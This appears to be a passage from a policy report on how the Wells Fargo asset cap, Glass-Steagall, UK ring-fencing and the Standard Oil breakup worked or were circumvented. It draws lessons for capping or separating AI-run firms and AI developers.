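Smaller banks gained too. Ruan and Vij (2025), in *Size-Based Regulation and Bank Fragility*, used the cap to study what happens when regulators restrict a large bank. Vij told Muccigrosso that the cap cost Wells Fargo 2.2 percent of all US bank deposits, or roughly $400 billion. McNamee, in *Wells Fargo shares rise as US Fed lifts growth cap*, cites a similar figure from the Wall Street Journal, which estimated what the bank would have gained if its deposits had grown at the national rate from 2019 to 2024. Vij said that Wells Fargo kept households and small customers and gave up larger corporate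 deposits, many of which went to regional banks.

The cap was meant to make Wells Fargo safer, but these deposits may have done the regional banks more harm than good. Ruan and Vij conclude that tighter regulation of large banks contributed to the weakness of smaller ones, which became obvious when several regional banks failed in 2023. Corporate deposits often far exceed the $250,000 per customer that the FDIC insures at each bank, so companies have a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

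For AI-run firms, the more basic problem is that capping one firm sends its customers to others. A cap on one firm would be enough for someone worried about that firm in particular, but limiting how much AI systems control in total would require capping all AI-run firms. Even that might fail, because the business could spread across more of them.

### Why the Federal Reserve lifted the cap

The work took almost seven years longer than planned, partly because the bank kept finding new problems. Levitt describes a manager who looked into a customer's complaint about an out-of-date balance and found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had no adequate system for ensuring that staff processed such deposits quickly. It had to check thousands of procedures for similar gaps, and it hired thousands of people to help. The executive responsible for each repair went before a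 panel that scored the work from 1 to 100, and a low score meant redoing some of it.

The Federal Reserve rejected Wells Fargo's first plan in 2018, and the bank later missed a deadline for a new one. The two sides took months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a reform. Outsiders could not tell how close the bank was to having the cap lifted, or even exactly what the regulator wanted, because bank supervision is largely confidential.

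On June 3, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that Wells Fargo had met all the conditions for lifting the cap. It had reviewed the bank's reforms and the outside assessments, and had done its own assessment. The timing was open to suspicion because the Trump administration was widely expected to loosen bank regulation. Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, had told Levitt she hoped the decision would not be political. The bank had also reached an agreement with the OCC over weak controls on money laundering less than a year before the cap was lifted.

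But Michael Barr, who had stepped down as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision to avoid a clash with the administration, publicly supported the decision. He credited "strict supervision holding the firm accountable," along with the bank's managers and directors, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review.

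Wells Fargo still had the ability and the wish to expand after seven years at a fixed size, and it started growing almost as soon as the cap was lifted. Its assets passed $2 trillion in the third quarter of 2025 and reached $2.15 trillion by the end of the year, about 10 percent above the old limit. In the fourth quarter it grew faster than any of the other seven US banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*.

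Whether a firm exceeds a cap also depends on what regulators measure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lists the assets of Wells Fargo's main bank as $1.852 trillion on March 31, 2026. If the cap had applied only to that subsidiary and were still in force, the bank would be under it, even though the whole company had passed the limit months earlier.

### Why the limit held

Levitt interviewed more than a dozen people close to the bank and the Federal Reserve and mentioned no breach of the cap in the article. The Federal Reserve had several advantages that a regulator of AI-run firms might lack. It was dealing with one familiar firm, which already reported its assets every quarter on a standard form. Outside auditors checked the bank's annual accounts, and government examiners work inside the largest banks year-round.

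The bank also had too much to lose by defying its regulators. The order allowed the Federal Reserve to add further restrictions if progress was too slow, and a bank that loses its charter or its deposit insurance cannot stay in business. Wells Fargo agreed to the cap and gave up its right to challenge it in court, so no judge ruled on whether the Federal Reserve could impose one on an unwilling bank. An AI-run shop or software company needs no federal charter, so it would have less to lose by fighting a cap.

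Investors added to the pressure. In October 2024, Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer when asked whether her bank was under a secret asset cap, and its shares fell 5 percent before she could deny it. That same month the OCC imposed another asset cap, limiting TD Bank's US retail business to $434 billion after investigations into money laundering.

Wells Fargo's managers also had a reason to cooperate, because they could expect the bank to grow again once they had satisfied the Federal Reserve. Breaking the limit would only have delayed that. A firm under a permanent cap has no prospect of release, so it would gain more from finding a way around the limit.

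## How was the separation of commercial and investment banking worn away?

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 restricted which businesses a bank could own, not how large the bank could be. Unlike the Wells Fargo freeze, it set no conditions for lifting its restrictions. Between 1987 and 1996 the Federal Reserve interpreted the act's phrase "engaged principally" so generously that a banking company could own a large securities firm. Congress repealed the section containing that phrase in 1999.

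### What the 1933 act separated

A commercial bank takes deposits and makes loans. An investment bank underwrites securities, meaning it buys a new issue of stocks or bonds and resells it to investors. It also deals in securities by trading them for its own account. "Glass-Steagall" usually refers to four sections of the Banking Act of 1933 that kept these businesses apart.

- Section 16 bars a national bank from underwriting or dealing in most securities. The main exceptions are bonds of the US government and general bonds of states and cities.
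- Section 21 bars a securities firm from taking deposits.
- Section 20 barred a bank in the Federal Reserve System from being affiliated with a company "engaged principally" in the securities business.
- Section 32 barred such a bank from sharing directors with a firm "primarily engaged" in that business.

J.P. Morgan & Co. had done both kinds of business and had to split. The bank kept its name, and some of its partners left to found a securities firm, Morgan Stanley. The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* points out that either firm could then grow to any size. The act also let securities firms compete with banks for borrowers, as long as they did not take deposits.

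Congress acted after waves of bank failures between 1930 and 1933. A Senate investigation led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora found that large banks had used their securities affiliates to speculate in the banks' own stock and to sell unwanted securities to depositors who came to the bank for impartial advice. Pecora's final report, which called the affiliates "a prolific source of evil," came out a year after the act, but Congress had followed the hearings closely.

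By the time the act passed, the major banks had already dissolved their securities affiliates because of the crash and the investigation. Section 20 mainly stopped banks from returning to that business, so it caused much less controversy in practice than it had in debate.

### Whether banks had sold worse securities

Economists later tested the charge that banks had misled investors. A bank that learned a borrower was in trouble could have its affiliate sell the borrower's bonds to the public. The borrower could then use the money to repay the bank, leaving investors with the loss. If banks did this often, the bonds they underwrote should have performed worse than those underwritten by independent investment banks, which had no loans to protect.

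Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, found the opposite. In their sample, securities that bank affiliates underwrote from 1921 to 1929 performed better than similar ones underwritten by independent firms. Kroszner and Rajan argued that investors knew about the conflict of interest and allowed for it, so banks had to stick to high-quality issues. James Ang and Terry Richardson also found that, among bonds issued from 1926 to 1934, those underwritten by bank affiliates had lower default rates. Manju Puri reached a similar result in another 1994 study.

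Eugene White looked at the other fear, that the securities business made banks fail. In a 1986 study, he found that 26.3 percent of all national banks failed from 1930 to 1933, compared with 6.5 percent of the 62 that had securities affiliates in 1929 and 7.6 percent of the 145 that did a large securities business through an internal department. Size probably explains part of this gap, since banks with securities businesses tended to be large city banks and many of the banks that failed were small rural ones. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that underwriting caused the wave of failures.

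None of this clears the banks of everything Pecora found, since a bank could underwrite sound bonds and still manipulate the price of its own stock. Some evidence also supports a milder separation. Kroszner and Rajan (1995), in *Organization Structure and Credibility*, found that banks got higher prices for the securities they underwrote when they kept underwriting more separate from lending. That supports barriers inside a banking group, but it also suggests that banks might set them up without a law.

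When the Federal Reserve loosened its reading of section 20 of the act in 1996, it cited research by Kroszner and Rajan, Ang and Richardson, and others as evidence that the reason for the separation "may have been inaccurate." Legislators who separated AI developers from AI-run firms would also be acting before anyone had much evidence of harm, and later studies could weaken their case in the same way.

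### How "engaged principally" became a percentage

The pressure to loosen the act came from competition. Another part of the 1933 law limited the interest that banks could pay depositors. When inflation pushed market interest rates far above that limit in the 1970s, savers moved their money to funds run by securities firms. Large companies turned from bank loans to commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt, because it was cheaper. Banks could not easily follow their customers into these markets, so they asked their regulators for permission.

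A case that the regulators lost made this easier. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down an OCC rule that let banks run what were in effect mutual funds. But the court also said that judges should give great weight to any reasonable interpretation of the act by the agency in charge of it, and that the OCC had failed to offer one. After that, the OCC and the Federal Reserve wrote long legal justifications for each new activity, and the courts usually accepted them. The regulators thus had far more room than they would have had under a consent decree like AT&T's, whose limits on lines of business a judge supervised. (Since 2024 federal courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, which would make this route harder today.)

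Section 20 did not ban all securities business by a bank's affiliates, which left the Federal Reserve room to allow some of it. In April 1987 its board voted three to two to let subsidiaries of Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust underwrite commercial paper, some municipal bonds and mortgage-related securities. Paul Volcker, the chairman, voted against the decision. It depended on two interpretations of section 20.

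The first was that "securities" meant only those that section 16 stopped banks from handling themselves. The board reasoned that it would be odd to forbid an affiliate to deal in government bonds when the bank itself could. The Securities Industry Association, which represented the banks' competitors, objected that section 20 made no such exception. It pointed out that in 1936 the board had exempted dealers in US government bonds from section 32, a similar provision, and that they would not have needed the exemption if section 32 did not cover them.

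The second interpretation was of "engaged principally." The banks wanted this to mean a company's main activity, which could have let restricted securities make up almost half of the business. The association thought any regular underwriting was too much. The board decided that the phrase covered any substantial activity, and that restricted securities would not be substantial if they brought in no more than 5 to 10 percent of the subsidiary's gross revenue. It set the initial limit at 5 percent, although the banks had proposed 10 to 15 percent.

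Congress briefly suspended new approvals of this kind, and the association sued. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld both interpretations in *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988). The judges criticized the board for ignoring its own 1936 rule, but they concluded from the congressional debates that legislators had worried only about speculative securities. They called "engaged principally" intrinsically ambiguous and accepted the board's reading as reasonable. They rejected the banks' reading because it would have let a bank affiliate with Merrill Lynch, which they thought the Congress of 1933 could not have intended.

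The court did strike down one part of the board's order, which barred each subsidiary from handling more than 5 percent of the national market in any type of restricted security. The judges held that Congress had worried about banks becoming too involved in securities, and that a limit on market share did not address that concern.

The Federal Reserve then loosened the test in stages. In January 1989 it allowed some subsidiaries to underwrite corporate bonds and stocks, though it delayed the stock business for at least a year. That September it raised the revenue limit to 10 percent. In 1993 it let firms adjust their figures for changes in interest rates, and in 1996 it stopped counting interest on most high-quality bonds as restricted revenue. In December 1996 it raised the limit to 25 percent, effective the following March. By then forty-one subsidiaries had permission to handle restricted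 securities.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) argued that the 10 percent limit had become stricter than intended. Stocks and corporate bonds brought in higher fees than commercial paper, so a firm could reach the limit without doing more business. Competition had also cut brokerage commissions, which counted as permitted revenue. None of the opponents disputed these facts. They justify raising the limit, but not to 25 percent in particular. To support that number, the board pointed out that New York's banking regulator had interpreted the same words in a state law as a 25 percent limit. It added that an activity was not necessarily substantial if 75 percent of the firm's business was something else.

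The Securities Industry Association warned that a 25 percent limit could make section 20 meaningless by letting banks combine with the country's largest investment banks. The board doubted this because the public accounts of several large investment banks did not clearly show that they could meet the limit. The association also warned that banks would have little reason to support a new law if the regulator had already given them most of what they wanted.

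In April 1997, a month after the new limit took effect, Bankers Trust agreed to buy Alex. Brown, a Baltimore investment bank. The Federal Reserve did enforce the limit, and had taken action against Swiss Bank Corporation in 1996 for breaking it, but banks could also comply without giving up any restricted business.

### How permitted business made room for restricted business

A revenue test limits a ratio, and a firm can lower a ratio by increasing the bottom number. Let P be a subsidiary's revenue from permitted business, R its revenue from restricted business and t the limit. The rule is

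R / (P + R) ≤ t, which means that R ≤ P × t / (1 − t).

The maximum restricted revenue a firm may earn is therefore proportional to its permitted revenue. Suppose a subsidiary earns $171 million a year from dealing in government bonds, and its parent then moves another $171 million of this business from the bank to the subsidiary. The table shows how much restricted revenue the subsidiary may earn under each limit, in millions of dollars.

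| Limit | With 171 of permitted revenue | With 342 of permitted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 9 | 18 |
| 10 percent | 19 | 38 |
| 25 percent | 57 | 114 |

Moving the bonds doubles the allowance, although the group deals in no more government bonds than before. The move and the higher limit together raise the allowance from $9 million to $114 million. Each extra dollar of permitted revenue allows about 5 cents of restricted revenue under a 5 percent limit and 33 cents under a 25 percent limit. Because the test used gross revenue, business that made almost no profit raised the allowance as much as profitable business with the same revenue.

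Officials of regional banks told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that they had to move poorly matched activities into the subsidiary just to make its total revenue large enough. The GAO's *Bank Powers* (1990) noted that a firm might have to deal heavily in government bonds that had little to do with its strategy. It also noted that moving profitable business out of a bank could leave the bank smaller, less diversified and less profitable, even though the law was meant to make banks safer.

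The test depended on the board's first interpretation, that government bonds were not securities under section 20. If they had been, adding them would have used up the allowance instead of increasing it. The appeals court removed the market share limit, which would have been much harder to get around because selling more government bonds does not reduce a firm's share of the commercial paper market.

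In mid-1989 restricted securities brought in only about 3 percent of the subsidiaries' revenue, below even the original limit, and regulators told GAO they had found no case of a subsidiary damaging its bank or parent company. The Federal Reserve required barriers, known as firewalls, between each subsidiary and its bank. For example, the bank could not guarantee commercial paper that the subsidiary underwrote or market the subsidiary's securities to its own customers. GAO approved of this gradual approach and contrasted it with the savings institutions of the 1980s, many of which had rushed into new businesses with too little supervision.

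Some commentators have proposed a Glass-Steagall for AI. If such a law barred developers from owning companies "principally" run by their models, a developer could combine an AI-run trading business with a large chain of shops run by human managers. The combined company would not be principally AI-run, and its AI-run part could grow along with the chain. A limit in dollars, or a ban on any AI-run business, would not have this problem.

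### The Citicorp-Travelers merger and the 1999 repeal

In April 1998 Citicorp, a large banking company, and Travelers Group agreed to merge. Travelers owned insurance companies and Salomon Smith Barney, one of the largest securities firms in the United States. The new company, Citigroup, would have about $751 billion in assets, making it the largest commercial banking organization in the world.

Two laws that people often confuse stood in the way of combining Travelers and Citicorp. Glass-Steagall restricted the securities business. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred companies that owned banks from most other businesses, including underwriting most kinds of insurance. But it gave new bank holding companies two years to sell or reorganize their forbidden businesses, and the Federal Reserve could add up to three one-year extensions. To use this grace period, Travelers applied to become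 a bank holding company and buy Citicorp, instead of having Citicorp buy Travelers.

The grace period did not cover Glass-Steagall, so from the day of the merger, restricted securities could bring in no more than a quarter of the revenue of each of Citigroup's securities units. Less than two years earlier, the Federal Reserve had doubted that the largest investment banks could stay within that limit. Now it let a banking company own one of them provided it stayed within the limit, which proved the Securities Industry Association's warning right.

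More than 425 people and organizations commented on the merger. Consumer Reports (1998) urged the Federal Reserve not to use the grace period to approve a merger of this type and size. If the Fed approved it anyway, the group wanted Citigroup to submit a plan for selling its insurance underwriting within two years. Other critics argued that Congress had meant the grace period only for companies with little forbidden business, or only for those that unexpectedly came under the law in 1956 and 1970.

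The Federal Reserve Board replied in its *Order Approving Formation of a Bank Holding Company* (1998) that the act made no such distinctions. The forbidden businesses would make up less than 15 percent of Citigroup's assets and less than 20 percent of its revenue, and the board had approved comparable cases before. In 1973, it had let a finance company with manufacturing businesses become a bank holding company on condition that it sell them. The board gave Citigroup two years to comply, with possible extensions, and did not first require a detailed plan for selling its insurers.

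The board had a strong case on the wording of the law. But the precedents involved much smaller companies, which had far less reason than Citigroup to expect Congress to change the law before the deadline. *Federal Reserve Approves Merger of Travelers and Citicorp* (1998), a memo the law firm Simpson Thacher wrote a week after the decision, remarked that the order made the deal seem ordinary.

The companies completed the merger in October 1998. Thirteen months later, Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which let companies that owned banks also own securities firms and insurers. According to American Banker's *Citi Gets More Time to Make Divestitures*, Citigroup could then keep most of what it had been ordered to sell. When the two years ran out in October 2000, the Federal Reserve gave Citigroup another year to deal with the rest, which amounted to less than 2 percent of its assets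 (Insurance Journal, 2000).

Congress had been debating similar bills for years, so the merger did not cause the repeal by itself. But after the merger, inaction by Congress would have forced the world's largest banking company to sell major businesses, rather than just keeping banks and insurers apart. A grace period in a law on AI-run firms could have the same effect if it let a firm become too large to break up easily and then lobby for an exemption.

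Congress repealed only sections 20 and 32. Sections 16 and 21 are still in force, so a bank still may not underwrite corporate stocks itself, and a securities firm still may not take deposits. But one parent company can own both, subject to federal limits on transactions between them. Although section 20 has been repealed, the Federal Reserve Board's *About Securities Underwriting and Dealing Subsidiaries* still lists the 25 percent test that interpreted it as a condition for approval to own a securities subsidiary of the old, limited type.

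### Whether the repeal contributed to the 2008 crisis

Less than a decade after the repeal, the United States had its worst financial crisis since the 1930s. McDonald (2016), in an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the claim that the repeal was to blame. The losses began with mortgages, and Glass-Steagall had never stopped banks from making or holding home loans. Lenders that were not banks made many of the worst loans and sold them to investment banks, which packaged them into securities for investors. Glass-Steagall allowed all of this as long as no commercial bank was involved.

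Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy set off the worst of the panic, was an investment bank with no large commercial bank affiliate. Section 16, which limits the mortgage securities that a bank itself can buy, was in force the whole time. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, argued that the old law would have made the crisis worse by preventing JPMorgan from rescuing the investment bank Bear Stearns. The law would also have hindered Bank of America's purchase of Merrill Lynch, a combination that the appeals court had cited in 1988 as an example of what Congress could not have wanted.

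Those who blame the repeal argue that it changed how banks behaved. Thomas Hoenig, the former FDIC vice-chair, said in 2013 that the more aggressive culture of securities firms had replaced the caution of commercial banks and led financial companies to take on more debt. A European Central Bank study described by the Congressional Research Service provides some support. It found that mortgage securities from groups that combined commercial and investment banking had a significantly higher default rate than those from independent investment banks. The researchers found no sign of the self-dealing that Pecora had described. Their evidence suggested instead that the banks had underestimated risks in order to win market share from established competitors. This reverses the pattern that Kroszner and Rajan found for the 1920s, so investors do not always protect themselves from a bank's poor judgment.

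Citigroup is the best example for this side. It lost tens of billions of dollars, much of it on mortgage securities that its own investment bank had put together, and needed a government rescue in November 2008. Under the original separation, a company with Citibank's insured deposits could not have owned that business, but it could still have lost heavily on ordinary mortgages, as many other banks did.

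The repeal probably made the 2008 crisis somewhat worse without being one of its main causes, since most of the failures would have been possible under the 1933 act. The stability after 1933 is also weak evidence that separation worked, because the same law created deposit insurance, which gave depositors a more direct reason not to panic. Canada never separated the two businesses in this way, and its banks came through both the 1930s and 2008 with less trouble than American ones.

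### The Volcker rule and ring-fencing

After the crisis, American and British legislators each tried a narrower separation. Section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans banks from proprietary trading, or trading securities for their own profit, and restricts their investments in hedge funds and similar funds. It is known as the Volcker rule, after the Federal Reserve chairman who was outvoted in 1987. The rule covers every company in a banking group, which makes it stricter in this respect than Glass-Steagall, which put fewer limits on affiliates. But a group may still underwrite securities and trade to serve its customers.

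That exception makes the rule hard to enforce. A bank may buy bonds because it expects customers to want them next week, but not because it expects the price to rise. The regulators, who took until the end of 2013 to write the details, had to infer a trader's purpose from evidence such as how long the bank held the bonds. At first they presumed that a position held for less than 60 days was proprietary unless the bank proved otherwise.

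In 2018, less than five years after regulators finalized the Volcker Rule's ban on proprietary trading by banks, Congress exempted most banks with no more than $10 billion in assets. In 2019 regulators stopped presuming that positions held for less than 60 days were proprietary trades, and began presuming that positions held for longer were not. In 2020 they allowed banks to invest in more kinds of funds, including many venture capital funds. The statute still bans proprietary trading by the banks it covers.

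The United Kingdom chose ring-fencing, which has applied since 2019. A large banking group must put its retail bank, which holds the deposits of households and small businesses, into a separate company with its own capital and limits on what it may do. The same parent may still own an investment bank, so ring-fencing is weaker than full structural separation. MPA's *UK banks gain more lending flexibility under revised ring-fencing regime* reports that the rules cover groups with at least £35 billion of retail deposits, currently Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK. The threshold was £25 billion until 2025.

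In May 2026 HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) concluded that ring-fencing still supports financial stability but should be more flexible. The government hopes its changes will increase bank lending by £80 billion, according to Davidson's *Treasury To Boost Lending With Ring-Fence Reforms* (2026). On July 14 the Treasury opened a consultation on the details. The same day, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, proposed scrapping its rules on services shared between a ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group, according to PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026).

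The most important proposal is the New Growth Allowance, which would let a ring-fenced bank do some business that the rules otherwise prohibit. Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT consults on ring-fencing reform* (2026) gives the proposed allowance as 10 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would get an allowance of £20 billion, rising to £30 billion if those assets grew to £300 billion.

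Like the American revenue test, the allowance would permit more restricted business as the permitted business grew. But it has some advantages over the American version. Parliament would have to authorize it openly, while the Federal Reserve based its percentage on an ambiguous phrase. Risk-weighted assets are also harder to inflate than gross revenue, because a bank generally needs more capital as they rise. Adding government bonds would not usually raise them, since the bonds' usual risk weight is zero.

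A related proposal would let ring-fenced banks lend to more kinds of financial firms. The Treasury has acknowledged a danger in this. FStech's *UK Treasury waters down post-2008 ringfencing regulations* quotes its warning that links within the financial system are associated with "higher levels of contagion and systemic risk."

The government plans to review the deposit threshold in 2028 and to set the allowance through secondary legislation, regulations that ministers make under an existing act, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT policy paper Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026). A later government could therefore raise the 10 percent figure without passing a new act, much as the Federal Reserve raised its limit from 5 percent to 25 percent without any change to section 20.

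## What did the breakup of Standard Oil change?

In 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the division of Standard Oil, which refined most of the country's oil, into 34 companies. It is the most famous American divestiture, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has called for similar treatment of AI companies. But for about ten years, the new companies hardly competed with one another. Unlike the Glass-Steagall Act, which bank regulators weakened by reinterpreting it, the Standard Oil order was weak from the start because it let the owners keep their shares in every new company.

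### How Standard Oil survived Ohio's order

Standard Oil began in Ohio in 1870. John D. Rockefeller and his partners took over refineries and pipelines in other states, and in 1882 they set up a trust to run them all as one business. The owners of 40 companies gave their shares to nine trustees in exchange for certificates. The trustees voted the shares, chose the companies' directors and paid the profits to the certificate holders. Seven men received almost two thirds of the certificates, and Rockefeller alone received 27.4 percent (Thompson 1919, *Trust Dissolution*).

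Ohio sued Standard Oil of Ohio in 1890 for joining the trust, whose trustees held all but seven of the company's 35,000 shares. The company argued that it had not joined, because its shareholders had signed the agreement as private individuals. The state's supreme court rejected this defense in March 1892 in *State v. Standard Oil Co.* Judge Minshall reasoned that a corporation has no will apart from the people who make it up, so if all the shareholders signed an agreement in order to control the company's business, the company had signed it too. He also concluded that an Ohio company had no power to put itself under a New York trust, and that the trust's purpose was an illegal monopoly.

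The state had asked the court to revoke the company's charter, but Ohio law set a five-year limit on such cases, and the trust was older than that. The court instead ordered the company to stop carrying out the trust agreement. The company could no longer let the trustees vote its shares or pay the trustees dividends that belonged to the real owners.

The trustees announced that they would dissolve the whole trust, which controlled 84 companies. They moved their shares in 64 of these into the other 20 and offered each certificate holder a proportional stake in the 20. But in 1897 a holder needed 194½ certificates, worth about $66,000, to get at least one share in each company. Anyone with fewer would have received fractional shares, which paid no dividends. Small holders therefore kept their certificates, which still paid dividends but gave them no vote in the companies. The trustees, their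 families and their associates exchanged theirs, and Thompson concludes that they controlled the group as completely as before. The figures come from Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, whose conclusion appears online as Observatory's *Chapter 18*.

In 1897 Ohio's attorney general asked the court to hold the company in contempt. The owners then switched to a holding company, a corporation that owns shares in other corporations. New Jersey was one of the few states that allowed this, having changed its law to do so. Bittlingmayer (1996) dates the legal basis for the holding company to 1888. In 1899 Standard Oil of New Jersey raised its authorized stock from $10 million to $100 million, took over the shares in the other companies, and gave its own shares to the certificate holders, one for one.

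The Ohio order had forbidden the Ohio company to treat trustees as its owners. Standard Oil of New Jersey really was its owner, under a charter that Ohio could not revoke, so the Ohio company could pay it dividends and follow its instructions. The contempt case was dismissed the next year. By 1893 only six states lacked antitrust laws, but Thompson notes that about 95 percent of the trusts had organized under the laws of those six. If a single state capped the size of the firms it chartered, an AI-run firm could likewise get its charter elsewhere.

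### What the Supreme Court found unlawful

The federal government sued Standard Oil under the Sherman Act in November 1906. Federal investigators had found that the group made 86.5 percent of the country's refined oil products in 1904. It was the only buyer of crude oil in large parts of the main oil fields, because it owned the only pipelines there.

The government accused Standard of using its size against competitors. It said Standard got secret discounts from railroads, kept competitors' oil out of its pipelines, cut prices only where it had competition, spied on other firms, and ran subsidiaries that posed as independent companies. Thompson describes how an Ohio refiner, George Rice, discovered one of the railroad deals through a lawsuit in 1885. The railroad charged Standard ten cents a barrel and Rice thirty-five, then gave Standard the extra twenty-five cents that Rice had paid.

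Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, notes that the Court also condemned predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors and then raising prices. The economist John McGee argued in 1958 that the evidence did not show Standard had done this, and scholars still disagree.

Read literally, the Sherman Act bans every agreement that restrains trade, which would cover many ordinary contracts. Chief Justice White's opinion in the *Standard Oil case* (1911) held that it bans only unreasonable restraints, a principle known as the rule of reason. The Court presumed from the combination of so many companies under one owner that the group intended to dominate the industry, and it found that the group's conduct made this presumption conclusive. The Court set no size limit for firms, and it based its presumption on the combination of companies,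 not on organic growth.

### Why the same people stayed in control

Standard's lawyers told the Court that a breakup would cut 54,616 miles of connected pipeline into eleven pieces and destroy the value of the smallest shareholdings. The Court upheld the breakup but gave the group six months to carry it out instead of thirty days. It also let the companies keep trading across state lines in the meantime, so that the public would not lose its oil supply.

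In *U.S. v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1911), the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri barred the parent company from voting its shares in the subsidiaries or collecting dividends on them. But the decree let the parent distribute those shares to its own shareholders, in proportion to what each already owned, and did not make Standard sell anything to outsiders.

The breakup left ownership close to what the trustees had arranged for themselves in 1892. A person who owned a quarter of the parent's 983,383 shares before the breakup still owned a quarter of the parent afterward, plus a quarter of its former holdings in each of 33 other companies. Small shareholders again received mostly fractions of shares. A shareholder needed about 28 shares in the parent to get one whole share in Standard Oil of Ohio.

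To stop the owners from recombining the companies, the court banned new trusts and any agreement among the companies on prices, output or management. But it did not stop the largest shareholders from electing the directors of all 34 companies. In a passage quoted by Thompson, the economist John Bates Clark complained that the courts had banned the usual methods of acting together "while leaving the motive for it as strong as before."

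Thompson thought the breakup might have worked if the court had given different companies to different groups of shareholders. One group might have received the refineries in Indiana, for example, and another those in California. But someone would have had to value each company to make the exchange fair, and Standard was so secretive that it published no accounts even for its shareholders. A pro rata split needs no valuation, because each shareholder gets the same percentage of every company as they held in the original firm. For the same reason, a pro rata split would leave an AI-run firm's owner in charge of every piece, unless the law counted entities under common control as one.

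One successor did break away. In 1912 the managers of Waters-Pierce, which sold oil across the South and in Mexico, refused to count the Standard shareholders' votes in an election of directors. When the Standard side sued, the managers argued that these shareholders were using their votes to evade the decree. A court temporarily barred Rockefeller and others from voting for the directors they wanted, and by 1913 the Pierce side had acquired control. The decree had failed to require this kind of separation, which came only after the managers defied the company's largest shareholders.

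### What happened to the shares

Standard Oil's shares rose after the breakup, suggesting that investors did not expect real competition to cut profits. On December 15, 1911, a share in the old company, including its claim on all the successors, sold for $640. Two years later the same holdings sold for about $1,230 and had paid about $160 in dividends. By October 1916, according to Thompson's figures, they were worth about $2,014.

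Frank Kellogg, who had argued the government's case, offered an innocent explanation for the rise in share prices. The trial had revealed how much Standard owned and earned, and investors had previously known little beyond its dividend. Thompson accepted that this explained part of the early rise but doubted it could explain why the shares were still climbing years later. Demand for gasoline was also growing fast, which would have raised profits with or without a breakup.

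*The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting* (Burns, 1977) used portfolios of shares to examine how breakups affected competition. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak and colleagues, 2004) looked for abnormal returns, which are gains or losses beyond what a share would normally have made, around the main events of the Standard Oil case and found none that were statistically significant. Investors may have expected the breakup to change little, or they may have predicted each ruling, so that the price had already moved. The result still counts against the lawyers' warning of ruin.

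The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* (2025) reports that Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in May 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. It treats this as a tripling of all the shareholders' wealth, but the share prices do not support that. Including dividends, shareholders slightly more than doubled their money in the two years after the breakup. Even that gain is a poor result for anyone who wanted the breakup to reduce the resources Rockefeller controlled.

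### How long the successors kept to their territories

Before 1911, Standard gave each of its marketing subsidiaries its own part of the country. The decree banned agreements to divide markets, but the companies could stay in their old territories without making a new agreement. When gasoline prices jumped in 1915, Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a new agency that enforces competition law, to investigate. The FTC (1917) reported that the successor companies had divided up the country and did not compete, and that a small group of investors owned a majority of the shares in each. Prices differed between territories by 2 to 8 cents a gallon, which the commission could explain only by the lack of competition.

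In 1923 a Senate committee led by Robert La Follette found that the territories were almost the same as before the breakup, according to Time.

By the end of 1927, the three or four men who had controlled Standard Oil's successors in 1911 no longer did, according to a new industry study summarized in the Federal Trade Commission's 1928 annual report. Of nearly 10,000 large shareholders in the oil companies surveyed, only 22 owned at least 1 percent of two or more companies in groups that might compete.

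The breakup let investors trade shares in each company separately. Before 1911, they could sell only a slice of the whole group. Afterward, an investor could sell Standard of Indiana and keep Standard of California, and the buyer might own none of the other successors. Over fifteen years of such sales, the successors came to have different owners with different interests.

The successors also began to enter each other's territories. Standard of New York competed with Standard of California on the Pacific coast, and with Standard of New Jersey in Texas and Arkansas. Standard of Indiana bought a company that competed with three of the other successors. But these were still exceptions. Each successor generally set the price of gasoline in its old territory, and most independent sellers followed within a day. The commission described price competition as "generally only sporadic, local, or temporary."

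### How the successors grew and merged again

The decree put no limit on how large a successor could become. *Corporate Structure as a Factor in Conservation in the Petroleum Industry*, a St. Louis Law Review note from about 1931, reports that the largest successor, Standard of New Jersey, had $292 million in invested capital just after the breakup and $1.26 billion by 1926. The whole group had $359 million at the end of 1906, so even allowing for inflation, Standard of New Jersey alone was bigger in 1926 than the group had been twenty years earlier. Standard of Indiana grew sixteenfold between 1911 and 1926, largely through mergers and acquisitions.

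In February 1931 the federal court in Missouri that had issued the decree let Standard of New York merge with another successor, Vacuum Oil. Vacuum mostly sold high-grade lubricants abroad, while Standard of New York sold gasoline and fuel oil at home. The court thought they would compete better together with the other large companies. The combined company later became Mobil.

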